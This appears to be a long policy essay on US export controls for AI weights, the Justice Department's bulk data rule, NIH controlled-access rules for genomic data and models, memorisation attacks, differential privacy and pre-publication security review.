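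Timing makes this worse, because officials worried about a model have a strong reason to act before its release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If a letter arrived the day before a conference, the university would have to hold back the model or risk a penalty to test its legal position, and most universities would hold it back.

A laboratory could tell whether its model exceeded the old threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but officials have not published an equivalent test for the abilities that led to the June order. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to explain its legal authority, its evaluation method and its plans for future cases (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could set out technical criteria in a temporary category on the control list. Criteria that described dangerous abilities as well as size would be less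 likely to go out of date than the old threshold.

### Free speech and the publication of weights

A rule requiring a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment protects scientific publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the exemption for published material broadly reflects these values. If the Commerce Department removed that exemption for weights, it would lose one of its best defences against a free-speech challenge.

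The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required a licence to post encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

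Publishing model weights is harder to defend as speech than publishing source code, because programmers can read code but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. The government could argue that posting weights is more like handing out a machine than publishing an article, and that it wants to control what the machine does. Supporters of open publication can reply that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and that a paper about a model is much harder to check without them. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it might allow a narrow restriction aimed at a proven danger. The government would have much more trouble defending a broad licensing system that let officials delay publication indefinitely.

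The argument is weaker still for hosted models, because a company that keeps its weights secret is not publishing them. Legion therefore argued instead that Fable counts as "informational materials". The Berman Amendment protects such materials, but only from restrictions imposed under the president's emergency economic powers. Commerce had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the EAR has no similar protection.

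## Restrictions on sharing datasets about people

Export controls rarely apply to medical records or genomes, because such data usually don't count as technology under those controls. Two other sets of US rules restrict who may receive them. The Justice Department's bulk data rule limits commercial deals that would give certain foreign recipients large amounts of Americans' personal data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reviews each request for sensitive data and refuses access to institutions in six countries. A team that trains AI on medical data may have to comply with both.

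### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

*Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) is a Department of Justice rule that President Biden ordered in February 2024 and that took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The department fears that their governments will use the data to blackmail officials, track soldiers and intimidate dissidents, and that AI will help them pick out targets from huge datasets. Many of its examples come from the advertising industry. In one, WIRED bought phone-location data from an American broker and found up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons.

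The rule mainly covers deals that give one of these governments, or a covered person, access to enough sensitive data. It applies to four forms of deal.

| Type of deal | Research example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokerage: selling data, licensing access or a similar commercial exchange | A Chinese university pays for a study and receives the records | Prohibited |
| Vendor agreement | A laboratory pays a Chinese cloud company to store its scans | Allowed with security measures |
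| Employment agreement | A laboratory employs an analyst who lives in Moscow | Allowed with security measures |
| Investment agreement | A Chinese fund buys a stake in a university spin-out | Allowed with security measures |

All four are prohibited if they give access to bulk genomes or to certain related data, such as broad surveys of a person's proteins. For other data, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sets the security measures. These measures must stop the covered person from seeing data that would identify anyone or that common tools could decrypt. The American side must also arrange audits and keep records for ten years. The rule also applies to data brokerage with other foreign recipients, who must agree by contract not to sell or license the same data to a country of concern or a covered person.

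A foreign organisation is a covered person if it is based in a country of concern or organised under the laws of one, or if such countries or other covered persons own at least half of it. A foreign individual is covered if they live mainly in one of the six countries, or work for one of their governments or for a covered organisation. A Chinese state university and its staff are therefore covered without appearing on any list. The department can also name others.

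Everyone in the United States counts as a US person whatever their citizenship, including a Chinese student on a visa, unless the department has named them individually. Dr Karimi, the Iranian-born Canadian postdoc whose access to unreleased weights might be a deemed export, would raise no problem under this rule while she worked in America. But a postdoc who moved home to Shanghai and kept a paid remote job with an American laboratory would become a covered person. Inviting someone to America just to give them the data would count as evasion.

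### How much data counts as bulk

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 US persons |
| Proteins, gene activity and similar broad biological data | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 US persons |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 US devices |
| Health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | 10,000 US persons |
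| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 US persons |
| A mixture of types | The lowest number that applies to any type in the mixture |

Laboratories have to add up the data they provide to the same recipient over twelve months to check whether the total reaches the minimum for restrictions. Some data are restricted in any amount, including precise locations around listed government sites and anything a seller markets as being about government staff.

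The rule covers data even after names have been removed, whereas American health privacy law generally lets medical researchers treat records as de-identified once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier. The department argues that governments can still identify people by combining anonymised data with other information. This risk is greater with genomes because relatives share much of their DNA. De-identification can help a laboratory meet CISA's requirements for a vendor or employee, but not if the data include bulk genomes.

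The rule doesn't cover data that anyone can lawfully get from an unrestricted public repository, much as export controls don't cover published models. This exclusion doesn't necessarily extend to what researchers make from public data. In one of the department's examples, a company computes face prints from public social media photos to train a recognition system, and the rule still covers the stored prints. A set of 1,001 American faces would exceed the threshold, though it would be tiny for AI training.

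### One dataset, different answers

Suppose an American university laboratory has genomes from 150 people in the United States and health records from 8,000. It has removed all names and addresses and wants to train a model that predicts heart disease.

The genomes exceed their threshold of 100. The health records alone would be below their own threshold, but the lowest threshold applies to a mixed dataset, so the whole collection counts as bulk. Removing 60 genomes probably wouldn't change this, because the remaining 90 would keep the threshold at 100 and the health records cover far more than 100 people. Removing all the genomes would change it, unless the laboratory also gave the same recipient records on more than 2,000 other people within a year.

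The answers below assume private funding unless the table mentions a federal grant.

| Recipient | Answer under the rule | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid co-author at a Shanghai university | Allowed | No commercial exchange |
| The same university, which funds the study and receives the data | Prohibited | The funding makes it data brokerage |
| Paid analyst living in Shanghai | Prohibited | Employment with access to bulk genomes |
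| The same analyst, without the genomes | Allowed | 8,000 health records are below the threshold |
| The same analyst, with 12,000 health records and no genomes | Allowed with security measures | Health data above the threshold |
| The same analyst and the full dataset, under a federal grant for this work | Exempt | The work falls within the grant |
| The same analyst and the full dataset, where a federal grant paid only for equipment | Prohibited | The hiring falls outside the grant |
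| Chinese postdoc living in Boston | Allowed | Counts as a US person |
| German company that buys a licence | Allowed with a contract | The company must agree not to resell to covered persons |

If the German company breaks its promise, the laboratory must tell the Justice Department within 14 days of finding out.

Because payment matters under the rule, the laboratory can give all 150 genomes to a Shanghai university for free but cannot pay one analyst in the same city to study them. In *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of official answers, the Department of Justice explains that wanting to collaborate or co-author a paper isn't normally the kind of "valuable consideration" that triggers the rule. This protects ordinary scientific exchange, but the data would be just as useful to an intelligence service that got it for free.

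Universities differ in how they describe the reach of the Justice Department's data security rule to their staff. University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program* warns that there is no educational exemption, so researchers and students living in the six countries could not access data. Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* says that the rule does not apply to every international collaboration, which is closer to the department's own answers. The Chicago warning is safe advice for anyone with a paid collaborator, but it could lead researchers to drop unpaid work that the rule allows.

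### Federal grants, licences and penalties

The Department of Justice says the exemption for federally funded work lets federal agencies set security conditions in their own grants, so that researchers don't face two sets of rules. The exemption doesn't mean that the government considers the work safe. An exempt project can also receive private money, as long as the federal grant directs or authorises the sharing itself. According to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*, NIH has issued its own rules, so an NIH-funded team that is exempt from the Justice Department's rule still has to check NIH's.

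In May 2026, NIH told grant holders that most foreign co-authorship means the project has a "foreign component", according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes. Even an unpaid co-author in Shanghai can therefore give a project a foreign component, so the laboratory should raise the collaboration with NIH before transferring any data.

Researchers can ask the Justice Department for a licence to make a prohibited deal, but officials start from a presumption of denial. An applicant would normally need a compelling reason, such as a public safety emergency, so a study of heart disease is unlikely to qualify.

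In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and the department adjusts the figure for inflation. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The penalties apply only to people who knew or reasonably should have known what they were doing, and a university with its own export control office would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

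### Controlled access at the National Institutes of Health

NIH supports repositories of genomes, medical records and other data that researchers can use only with permission. An application usually goes through five steps:

1. The researcher describes the project and names the datasets, and an official at their institution signs the request.
2. Federal staff check that the project fits what the participants agreed to.
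3. The researcher and the institution accept a user agreement. They promise to use the data only for the approved project, not to identify participants and not to pass the data on.
4. The institution confirms that the computers holding the data will meet NIH's security standard.
5. The researcher reports on the project each year and deletes the data when it ends.

Since January 2025, the standard for users has been NIST SP 800-171, which a federal standards agency wrote for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. In September that year, NIH (2025) also set common rules for long-term repositories that it supports and that use federal employees to review requests. These repositories had to adopt standard access procedures by 1 November 2025, and security and transparency standards by 25 February 2026. A repository that can't comply may move its data to one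 that does. Developers, who need the data to build or maintain software, have separate terms, which NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) changed in April 2026.

On 2 April 2025, NIH announced that institutions in countries of concern could no longer use its controlled-access data. Unlike the Justice Department's rule, this bar doesn't depend on payment or on the number of people in the dataset. If the 150 genomes were in an NIH repository, the Shanghai university could not get them even as an unpaid partner, and an approved American user could not forward them to it. The bar is based on the institution's location, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply through that university.

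A weakness of this system is that approved users can often download the data, after which NIH has to trust them to keep their promises. Barring institutions in China does not stop a laboratory in the United States from handling the data carelessly. GAO, Congress's auditor, has recommended that NIH actively monitor whether users of human genomic data follow the rules.

### The December 2025 draft policy

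In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed extending controlled access to human data from all the research it supports, wherever researchers store the data. The draft covers eleven types of data. Nine of them, including genomes, health data and biometric identifiers, come from the Justice Department's rule. NIH added clinical trial data on individual participants and images of the face or head.

The draft has no minimum number of people for these types, so a single brain scan would need protection. Researchers could share such data openly in only two situations:

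- The participants have explicitly agreed to open sharing, and the institution has found that it poses very low risk.
- Federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises open sharing.

Repositories outside NIH could hold the data if they reviewed each request, verified the requester's identity, restricted sharing with the six countries and followed a security standard such as NIST's. Requiring users to register would not be enough. Institutions would have to assess the risk of data they had already shared, but not withdraw it.

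If NIH funded the invented heart-disease dataset, the draft would require controlled access to it even if the laboratory removed every genome. If the genomes stayed in, the laboratory would also fall under NIH's genomic sharing policy, which the draft would apply to any study with at least 100 people's genomes. The laboratory would normally have to put the genomic data in an approved NIH repository within six months of generating them, though the draft would also narrow who could receive them.

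AI researchers would notice the rule on head images most. Many of them train models on brain scans that anyone can download today, but they would usually have to apply for access to future NIH-funded scans. This would help protect privacy, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from some scans. But a student who wants to try a new method on a few hundred scans would have to wait for approval, and might need a secure computer system first.

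NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) lists 142 submissions from universities, medical societies, patient groups, data archives and working groups within NIH. OpenNeuro, which shares brain scans openly, also responded.

Lucina Uddin, a researcher at UCLA, objected early on that de-identified data, including brain images, should not have to meet the NIST requirements, because scientists at poorer institutions can't easily meet them. She thought this "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of the University of California San Diego, who helps lead studies whose data thousands of researchers use each year, supported protecting participants. But she called full compliance by every institution disproportionate, because the standard was written for government information that could affect national security.

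Their argument is persuasive for de-identified brain scans with little other information attached. It is weaker for genomes linked to long medical histories, which are much easier to trace to a person and stay sensitive for life. A standard with two or three levels would fit this range better than a single demanding one. The draft leaves some room for this, since it accepts standards "equivalent" to NIST's and NIH has asked whether to remove any types from the list.

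Comments on the proposal closed on 18 March 2026. Harvard Medical School still listed it as under consideration in mid-November, so researchers don't yet have to follow it. The 2025 bar and the existing repository standards already apply.

### UCLA's review, eighteen months late

On 23 October 2026, two UCLA vice chancellors announced by email that the university would review certain data sharing with the six countries. They cited the Justice Department's rule and an NIH policy on human biological samples, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026). They also encouraged staff to set up contracts when transferring research materials and to consult the export control office before dealing with countries under US sanctions.

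A contract is a sensible starting point for a review because it records most of the facts that decide a case: who will receive the data, what the data contain and whether anyone is paying. The reviewer must then count the people in the dataset and check what any federal grant covers. But there is no contract when a researcher simply emails a spreadsheet to an old colleague, and the researcher may never think of the export office, especially if the data are medical.

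The announcement came more than 18 months after the Justice Department's rule took effect, and a year after its audit duties began. The rule applied to UCLA's researchers throughout, whether or not the university had told them. More than a dozen other universities, including Cornell and the University of Florida, had already acted. UCLA did not immediately respond when the student newspaper asked about the delay. UCLA's email followed the Pentagon's August order to audit its foreign ties, which may have given it a reason to hurry, though the university hasn't confirmed a connection.

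The Daily Bruin describes the requirements as a ban on sharing sensitive data with people or organisations "associated with" the six countries. The Justice Department's rule is narrower. It doesn't cover a Chinese citizen working in Los Angeles or, in most cases, an unpaid exchange between co-authors. Researchers who remember only the newspaper's summary may avoid colleagues whom no rule excludes. A one-page list of examples would help them more than a general warning.

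The list of six countries may also change. In July 2026, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), showed that the rule was still in force and that Venezuela was still among its defined terms. UCLA's notice in October also listed Venezuela. A university that copies the list into its own forms has to keep its copy current.

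### UK Biobank and the case for keeping data in one place

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers. For years it let approved researchers download copies. In 2024 it made its own cloud platform the normal route for new access, so researchers now run their code on the platform and are meant to export only their results. In a well-run secure research environment such as this, the owner can see what users do, check what they export and close their accounts. NIH can also close an account, but that doesn't recover files the user has already copied.

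UK Biobank has also been more open than NIH to applicants from abroad, and was still approving projects from Chinese institutions in 2025, after NIH had barred them. British critics have worried about this, with some reason, because a foreign government could learn from the results even if no individual record left the platform. The platform can't protect copies that researchers downloaded before the change. Its protection also depends on how well it checks exports, since an approved user could otherwise take records out in a results file.

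The American ban is simpler to enforce and stops one direct route to the data. If a foreign intelligence service wants American genomes, refusing to send them to universities that must obey that service's government is a reasonable precaution. The added protection is much harder to estimate, because a determined government could hack an approved user, recruit someone inside an American laboratory or buy similar data from a broker, although the Justice Department's rule makes buying harder.

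The harm to research is easier to see. Scientists in the six countries can no longer check an American result against the original NIH data, and American scientists lose partners who might have spotted an error or supplied comparable patients. This matters for medical AI because a model that works on American records may fail elsewhere. A partner in Shanghai could still test a finished model on local patients if the rules let the American team send it. But if the model performed badly, the partner couldn't examine the training data to find out why.

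Controlled access slows reproduction even for Americans, because a second team must apply, wait and pay for a secure system before it can repeat an analysis. A shared platform removes some of this work, because every approved team can run its code on the same version of the data without building its own secure system. However, users must pay for computing on the platform and can use only the chips and software it offers, which may seriously limit a group that wants to train a large model.

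For genomes and detailed medical histories, a platform with strict export checks seems better than allowing downloads but banning users from certain countries, because it also guards against careless or dishonest domestic users. NIH could keep the ban for its most sensitive data and still let more foreign researchers run approved code without seeing individual records. For low-risk data from people who agreed to open sharing, neither control adds enough protection to justify the delay. Platforms also have to decide whether trained model weights count as results, since a model may memorise some of its training records.

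## Sharing models trained on restricted data

NIH treats the weights of generative models, which produce new content such as text or DNA sequences, as restricted data if the models learned from restricted data. NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) applies to anyone approved to use NIH's controlled-access human genomes. These approved users may train a generative model if NIH has agreed to that use, but they may share the model, including its weights, only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep the model after the project closes. They also may not paste controlled-access data into public AI tools.

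These limits come from the user agreement that researchers sign, which already restricted "data derivatives". NIH defines these as data derived from controlled-access datasets, including single-letter DNA variants, datasets in which software has filled in missing variants, and anything else NIH designates. NIH could therefore classify models as derivatives without showing that any particular model contains someone's genome.

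Under the agreement, a partner at another university needs separate approval before receiving the weights. A professor who changes universities must close the project first, which means destroying the model. When a project closes, the university may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to support its published results. The notice has no such exception for models, so a laboratory may have to delete a model while keeping some of its training data.

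Researchers may still publish papers about the model, and NIH encourages them to. If someone posts the weights by mistake, the university must tell NIH within 24 hours of noticing. NIH can then cut off the university's access to all controlled-access genomic data.

### Which models count as derivatives

The notice doesn't define "generative". The term clearly covers a model that writes new DNA sequences, but probably not the hypothetical heart-disease model, which predicts a patient's risk from their data. The laboratory would then have to ask whether the model's weights are "data derived from" the genomes under the general definition, and a cautious lawyer might well say they are. Whether a model is generative is a poor guide to privacy risk, because researchers have shown that models that predict traits from genomes can reveal who was in their training data too.

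The notice doesn't mention model outputs, so it is unclear whether synthetic genomes count as derivatives too. NIH's separate terms for software developers also require them to destroy derivatives at the end of a project, but their examples of derivatives don't include models.

Under its bulk data rule, the Justice Department considers what a model can reveal, whereas NIH considers the data used to train it. In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data and gives covered persons licensed access to the chatbot. The rule prohibits this if the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data.

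### A temporary pause with no end date

In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* described the limits as a temporary pause. NIH was worried that generative models might memorise their training data and leak it. It asked for comments by 16 July on the risks and ways to reduce them, and said it intended to issue guidance on how researchers could keep and share such models.

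NIH doesn't seem to have issued that guidance. It has released the comments in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but its draft data policy of December 2025 proposed no rule for generative models. *Data Sharing in Digital Age* (Boja, 2026), a talk by an official at NIH's National Cancer Institute, presented the 2025 limits as current in March 2026 and labelled the topic "pre-decisional". NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed no guidance on sharing trained models in August, though parts of it are out of date.

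Until guidance is issued, researchers can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using their model. Each approval lasts one year, so a group that wants to keep its model has a good reason to keep renewing the project instead of finishing it.

### How a model can reveal its training data

Memorisation means that a model's weights store particular training examples as well as general patterns. It makes two kinds of attack possible:

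- **Training-data extraction** recovers an example from the model. The attacker typically enters the beginning of a record and lets the model complete it.
- **Membership inference** tells whether a person's record was in the training set. It works because models usually predict their training examples better than similar examples they have never processed.

Membership inference can reveal a person's diagnosis if everyone in the training set had the same disease, though the attacker must already have the person's record. A foreign intelligence service with an official's DNA could use the attack to check whether the official had taken part in a study of psychiatric patients.

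*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few hundred genetic variants, checked against consumer genealogy databases, are enough to identify most people. A model could therefore expose someone by reproducing only a small part of their genome.

### Two experiments on genomic models

Nemecek and colleagues measured leakage by planting sequences in the training data and trying to recover them. They fine-tuned four DNA models, each on 1,000 sequences of 256 DNA letters. In separate runs, the sequences came from a bacterium, yeast, a multi-species collection or a random generator. They added 100 random "canary" sequences of 64 letters to each set, inserting a quarter of the canaries once each and the rest 5, 10 or 20 times each.

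They then entered the start of each canary and searched for the model's most likely continuations. In a separate test of membership inference, they compared how well each model predicted training sequences and new ones. They scored this test by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training sequence as more likely to be from the training data than a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

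| Model | Number of weights | Canaries recovered | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | 7 billion | 100% on real DNA, even when inserted once; 63–69% on random DNA | 0.70–0.79 |
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 8–12% when inserted once; 88–100% when inserted 20 times | 0.72–0.76 |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 18–40% when inserted 20 times | 0.73–0.74 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | About 12–15%, however often inserted | 0.71–0.74 |

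Evo's result is the most worrying because the researchers had fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Every canary planted among real DNA could be recovered from Evo, even though so few new weights might be expected to have little room for memorising. Removing duplicates from the training data greatly reduces memorisation in text models, but it would not have protected the canaries that appeared only once.

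No single test was enough to show that a model was safe, and a laboratory that ran only one could easily have cleared the wrong model. Extraction worked less well on DNABERT-2 than on the other models, but DNABERT-2 predicted the canaries much better than new sequences, so it had retained something about them. SimpleDNALM showed almost no such gap, yet most of the canaries it had trained on 20 times could be extracted.

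The experiment is weaker evidence about patients, because none of the training sets was a collection of patients' genomes and the canaries were random strings. The repeated canaries also added 900 entries to 1,000 ordinary ones, far more duplication than a careful laboratory would allow. The researchers fitted the membership attack using sequences whose membership they already knew, which gave it an advantage. However, training sets this small are common when a laboratory fine-tunes a model on its own patients' data. Earlier research cited in the study found that membership attacks on language models barely beat guessing when the training set was huge, but worked better on models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets.

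The second experiment used human data. In *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025), Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin trained models on the chromosome 22 variants of 2,504 people from a public collection. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and trained a model about a tenth of that size from scratch. Their attack combined a model's prediction errors with features of the variants the model generated, such as how often each type of mutation appeared.

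The smaller model leaked less on average, and the larger one memorised a good deal, but results varied considerably between rounds. Attacks on smaller groups of people tended to succeed more often. Belfiore and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfitted because the dataset was too small for it. Larger models don't always leak more, though. In the canary tests, DNABERT-2 leaked far fewer repeated sequences than SimpleDNALM, which has about a ninth as many weights.

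There is less evidence on models trained on patients' notes. Nemecek and colleagues say that in 2025 some of the same researchers tested a language model fine-tuned on electronic health records and found limited but measurable leakage.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. Under the usual method, at each training step the program works out how each record would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model.

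Two numbers describe the strength of the guarantee. Epsilon (ε) measures how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Suppose an attacker says "yes" whenever a person seems to have been in the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of real members who get a yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of outsiders who get one. The guarantee means that, for any attack:

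true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The table assumes that δ is 0.00001 and that the attacker tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.001, or one outsider in a thousand.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful cap (the formula gives 298%) |

Suppose an attacker has DNA from 100,000 people, including the 150 whose genomes trained a model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags about 100 outsiders. If the model was trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, the attack can correctly flag fewer than one member on average, so the list is almost useless. If the model was unprotected and the attack caught 30% of members, the list would have 45 correct names out of 145, which an intelligence service might consider worth pursuing.

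At ε = 8, the guarantee is too weak to show that a model is safe, so a reviewer would have to rely on tests. The model may still be hard to attack, because the formula only caps an attacker's success and real attacks usually do worse. The AUC scores in the canary experiment can't be compared directly with these caps, because AUC averages over all false-positive rates and is a poor measure of how many people an attacker could pick out with confidence.

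The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Many DNA models train on short stretches of sequence, so a laboratory could protect each stretch while leaving the person who supplied thousands of them exposed. A guarantee that covers one person at a time is also weaker if the dataset includes that person's relatives. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that family ties and other correlations in genomes degrade the protection.

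Differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate, because the noise hides real patterns as well as individual records. The loss tends to be largest for small datasets, where each person contributes more of the pattern. This is a problem in medicine, where small patient groups are also most in need of protection. Nemecek and colleagues cite one earlier study which found that differential privacy protected models that predict traits from genomes but measurably reduced their usefulness, and another which found that large pretrained language models can learn well under it. The loss depends so much on the data and the task that a laboratory has to measure it for each model.

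Privacy protection doesn't always reduce accuracy. Belfiore and colleagues also trained their models with ε = 1, which generally made the attacks less successful. The small model trained this way matched the real mix of mutation types better than their other models did. The researchers suggest that the noise discouraged overfitting, though they used only one chromosome and a modest dataset.

### Alternatives to releasing the weights freely

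A laboratory can train its model inside a secure research environment and ask the staff to check it before it leaves. Staff in such environments have long checked tables and graphs for details that could identify someone, but they can't inspect millions of weights by eye. GRAIMATTER, one of two British projects that have worked on this problem, published its recommendations in 2022. It advised researchers to say at the start if they want to take a trained model out, so that they and the staff can plan for the check. It also warned that some types of model, such as k-nearest neighbours, store records from their training data as part of how they work.

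SACRO, which followed in 2023, developed software to help staff check research results. Its tools for AI models warn researchers about risky settings during training and run simulated attacks on the finished model, including membership inference. Staff then read the results and decide whether to release the model. This is more useful than a ban because a researcher whose model fails can change the settings and try again. But the tools at first covered mainly conventional models such as decision trees, and a DNA model with seven billion weights is much harder to test thoroughly.

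Federated training avoids moving the records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the changed weights to a coordinator, who averages them and sends the result back for another round. Researchers have tried this with UK Biobank data. Federated training reduces the risk of someone stealing a central database, but the finished model can still memorise patient data, and the weight updates can also reveal information. It may not meet NIH's requirements either, because a hospital that trains a generative model on controlled-access genomes would share weights derived from them with its partners in every round, and those partners would all have to be approved users.

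With query-only access, outsiders send questions to a model that the laboratory hosts. The server can limit the number of questions and hide the model's probabilities. Hosting alone doesn't stop extraction, because an attacker can still try to get training data out through ordinary questions.

NIH already allows something similar for imputation servers, which fill in missing variants by comparing a user's data with a large reference collection. Users upload DNA data to an approved server and receive encrypted results but not the reference genomes, and the server deletes the data after seven days. In its draft policy, NIH (2025) asked whether approved users should be able to run their own servers, which they currently can't. The servers would need protection against known attacks, and NIH or another federal agency would have to fund or operate them. A laboratory therefore may not be allowed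 to offer outsiders a hosted generative model, even if it keeps the weights on its own servers.

Releasing synthetic data withholds the most, because the laboratory shares only artificial records and keeps both the real ones and the model. However, if the model has memorised patients' records, some of the artificial records may be copies of real ones. Artificial records may also be poor substitutes for real data. Belfiore and colleagues found that their models produced correctly formatted variants, but none reproduced the statistics of the original data, and the models often placed variants outside the chromosome's real range. Such data might help a student test whether a program runs, but it is probably unsuitable for drawing conclusions about genetics.

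### Whether one rule should cover every model

NIH's rule sets the same limits for all generative models, although the experiments found large differences between them. A model trained with strong differential privacy is restricted as much as one that reproduces its training data. Researchers must delete both when the project ends, so another team that wants to check the result has to get approval to use the genomes and pay to train the model again.

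AMIA's *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), from an association of more than 6,000 medical informatics professionals, makes a related complaint that NIH's draft data policy sets controls by data type alone. It asks NIH to consider context, technical safeguards and intended use as well, and to clarify whether secure environments and federated analysis would meet the policy's requirements.

Temporarily stopping all releases was reasonable because a mistake would be permanent. Nobody can recall released weights or replace a patient's genome, and in March 2025 NIH had no agreed test for identifying models that leak training data. The canary results a year later support NIH's caution, because they show how easily a single test can miss a problem.

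That argument weakens as the pause goes on. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone could detect a person's DNA in a pooled sample even if it made up only 0.1% of the total, and NIH restricted public access to summary statistics from genetic studies. It didn't reopen most of them until 2018, and ten years would be a very long time to wait for a decision about models. NIH's December 2025 draft gives genomic summaries as an example of data that typically don't need controls.

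A better permanent rule would depend on evidence about each model. NIH could allow open release if the developers had used person-level differential privacy with a small ε and the model had withstood several kinds of attack. Models that didn't meet both conditions could stay with approved users or on a server that outsiders can query. Developers should at least be able to keep an encrypted copy of any model behind a published result, as they can with the data.

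### Who could certify a model

The developers know their model best, but they want to publish it, so they shouldn't be the only judges. Universities already sign NIH's data requests and could sign for models too, though few have staff who can run these attacks competently. An outside testing company would need access to the genomes, because a membership test requires both records that were in the training set and comparable records that were not.

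NIH's repositories are probably the best place for the work, since they already hold the data. They would need new specialists and computing power, and the committees that now approve data requests would have to learn to judge models. Operators of secure research environments could do the same for models trained on their systems.

Certifiers would also need to examine how the developers trained the model, because nobody can confirm a claim that ε is 1 by looking at the weights. They would have to check the code, the amount of noise, whether the guarantee protects people or only fragments of their DNA, and how many trial runs the team made, since choosing the best of many runs can reveal a little more about the data.

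Certification based on attacks could also go out of date, because a model that resists today's attacks may fail against later ones. If outsiders use the model through a server, NIH could repeat the tests and shut the model down if it failed. If the developers had already released the weights, NIH could only warn patients that their data were at risk.

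## Security review before models, code and papers are published

In a security review before publication, someone other than the authors considers who could misuse a model, dataset, program or paper, and how. Even a model that leaks no patient records may be useful to a foreign army. Few AI researchers face such a review. Funders mostly check people and partners before the work starts, and export law exempts most published research, so authors who want to publish usually decide for themselves whether to release their work.

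### What reviewers could examine and decide

Dr Hale, the fictional Pentagon applicant, plans to post the weights, code and training images of her drone-navigation model. A reviewer would ask how well the model works on a real drone, how much skill a user needs, and whether people can already download something as good. The reviewer would also check data agreements and contracts, partly because withholding the weights, or giving a sponsor a veto, can end an export exemption.

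| Decision | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Paper, code, data and weights | Nobody can undo it |
| Withhold weights or data | The paper and perhaps the code | Others can't fully check the result |
| Release in stages | A weaker version first | Someone may copy the full version in the meantime |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Weights or hosted access, after approval | Vetting takes staff, and approved users can leak weights |
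| Hold back | Nothing for now | Other scientists can't use or correct the work |

These choices depend on one another. If Hale withheld the weights but posted the code and images, a rival could probably retrain her small model within weeks. Withholding the images too would slow the rival much more, but would also stop honest researchers from repeating her work.

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February and withheld the largest because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had trained and posted their own copy. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it limited access to a large model only until someone else built one.

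A university committee could review a project early and include someone who understands security. Conference reviewers see a project late, and many AI researchers post their paper and code online before the conference decides whether to accept the paper. Leading AI conferences also hide authors' names from reviewers, so reviewers can't check a team's partners or funders.

### The Alan Turing Institute's proposal

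The Turing Institute proposed a standard review in its April 2025 report, *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*. Megan Hughes, a research associate at the institute, was the lead author. DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* calls the report the first study of its kind to focus on AI.

The study found that academic incentives discourage caution. According to Infosecurity Magazine, journals often reject papers without data and code, so a researcher who withholds either for security reasons may not get the paper published. Government guidance isn't binding, and academics who want advice have to deal with many departments. Some academics also have financial reasons to accept money from doubtful sources, or to take better-paid jobs at organisations that could exploit their expertise.

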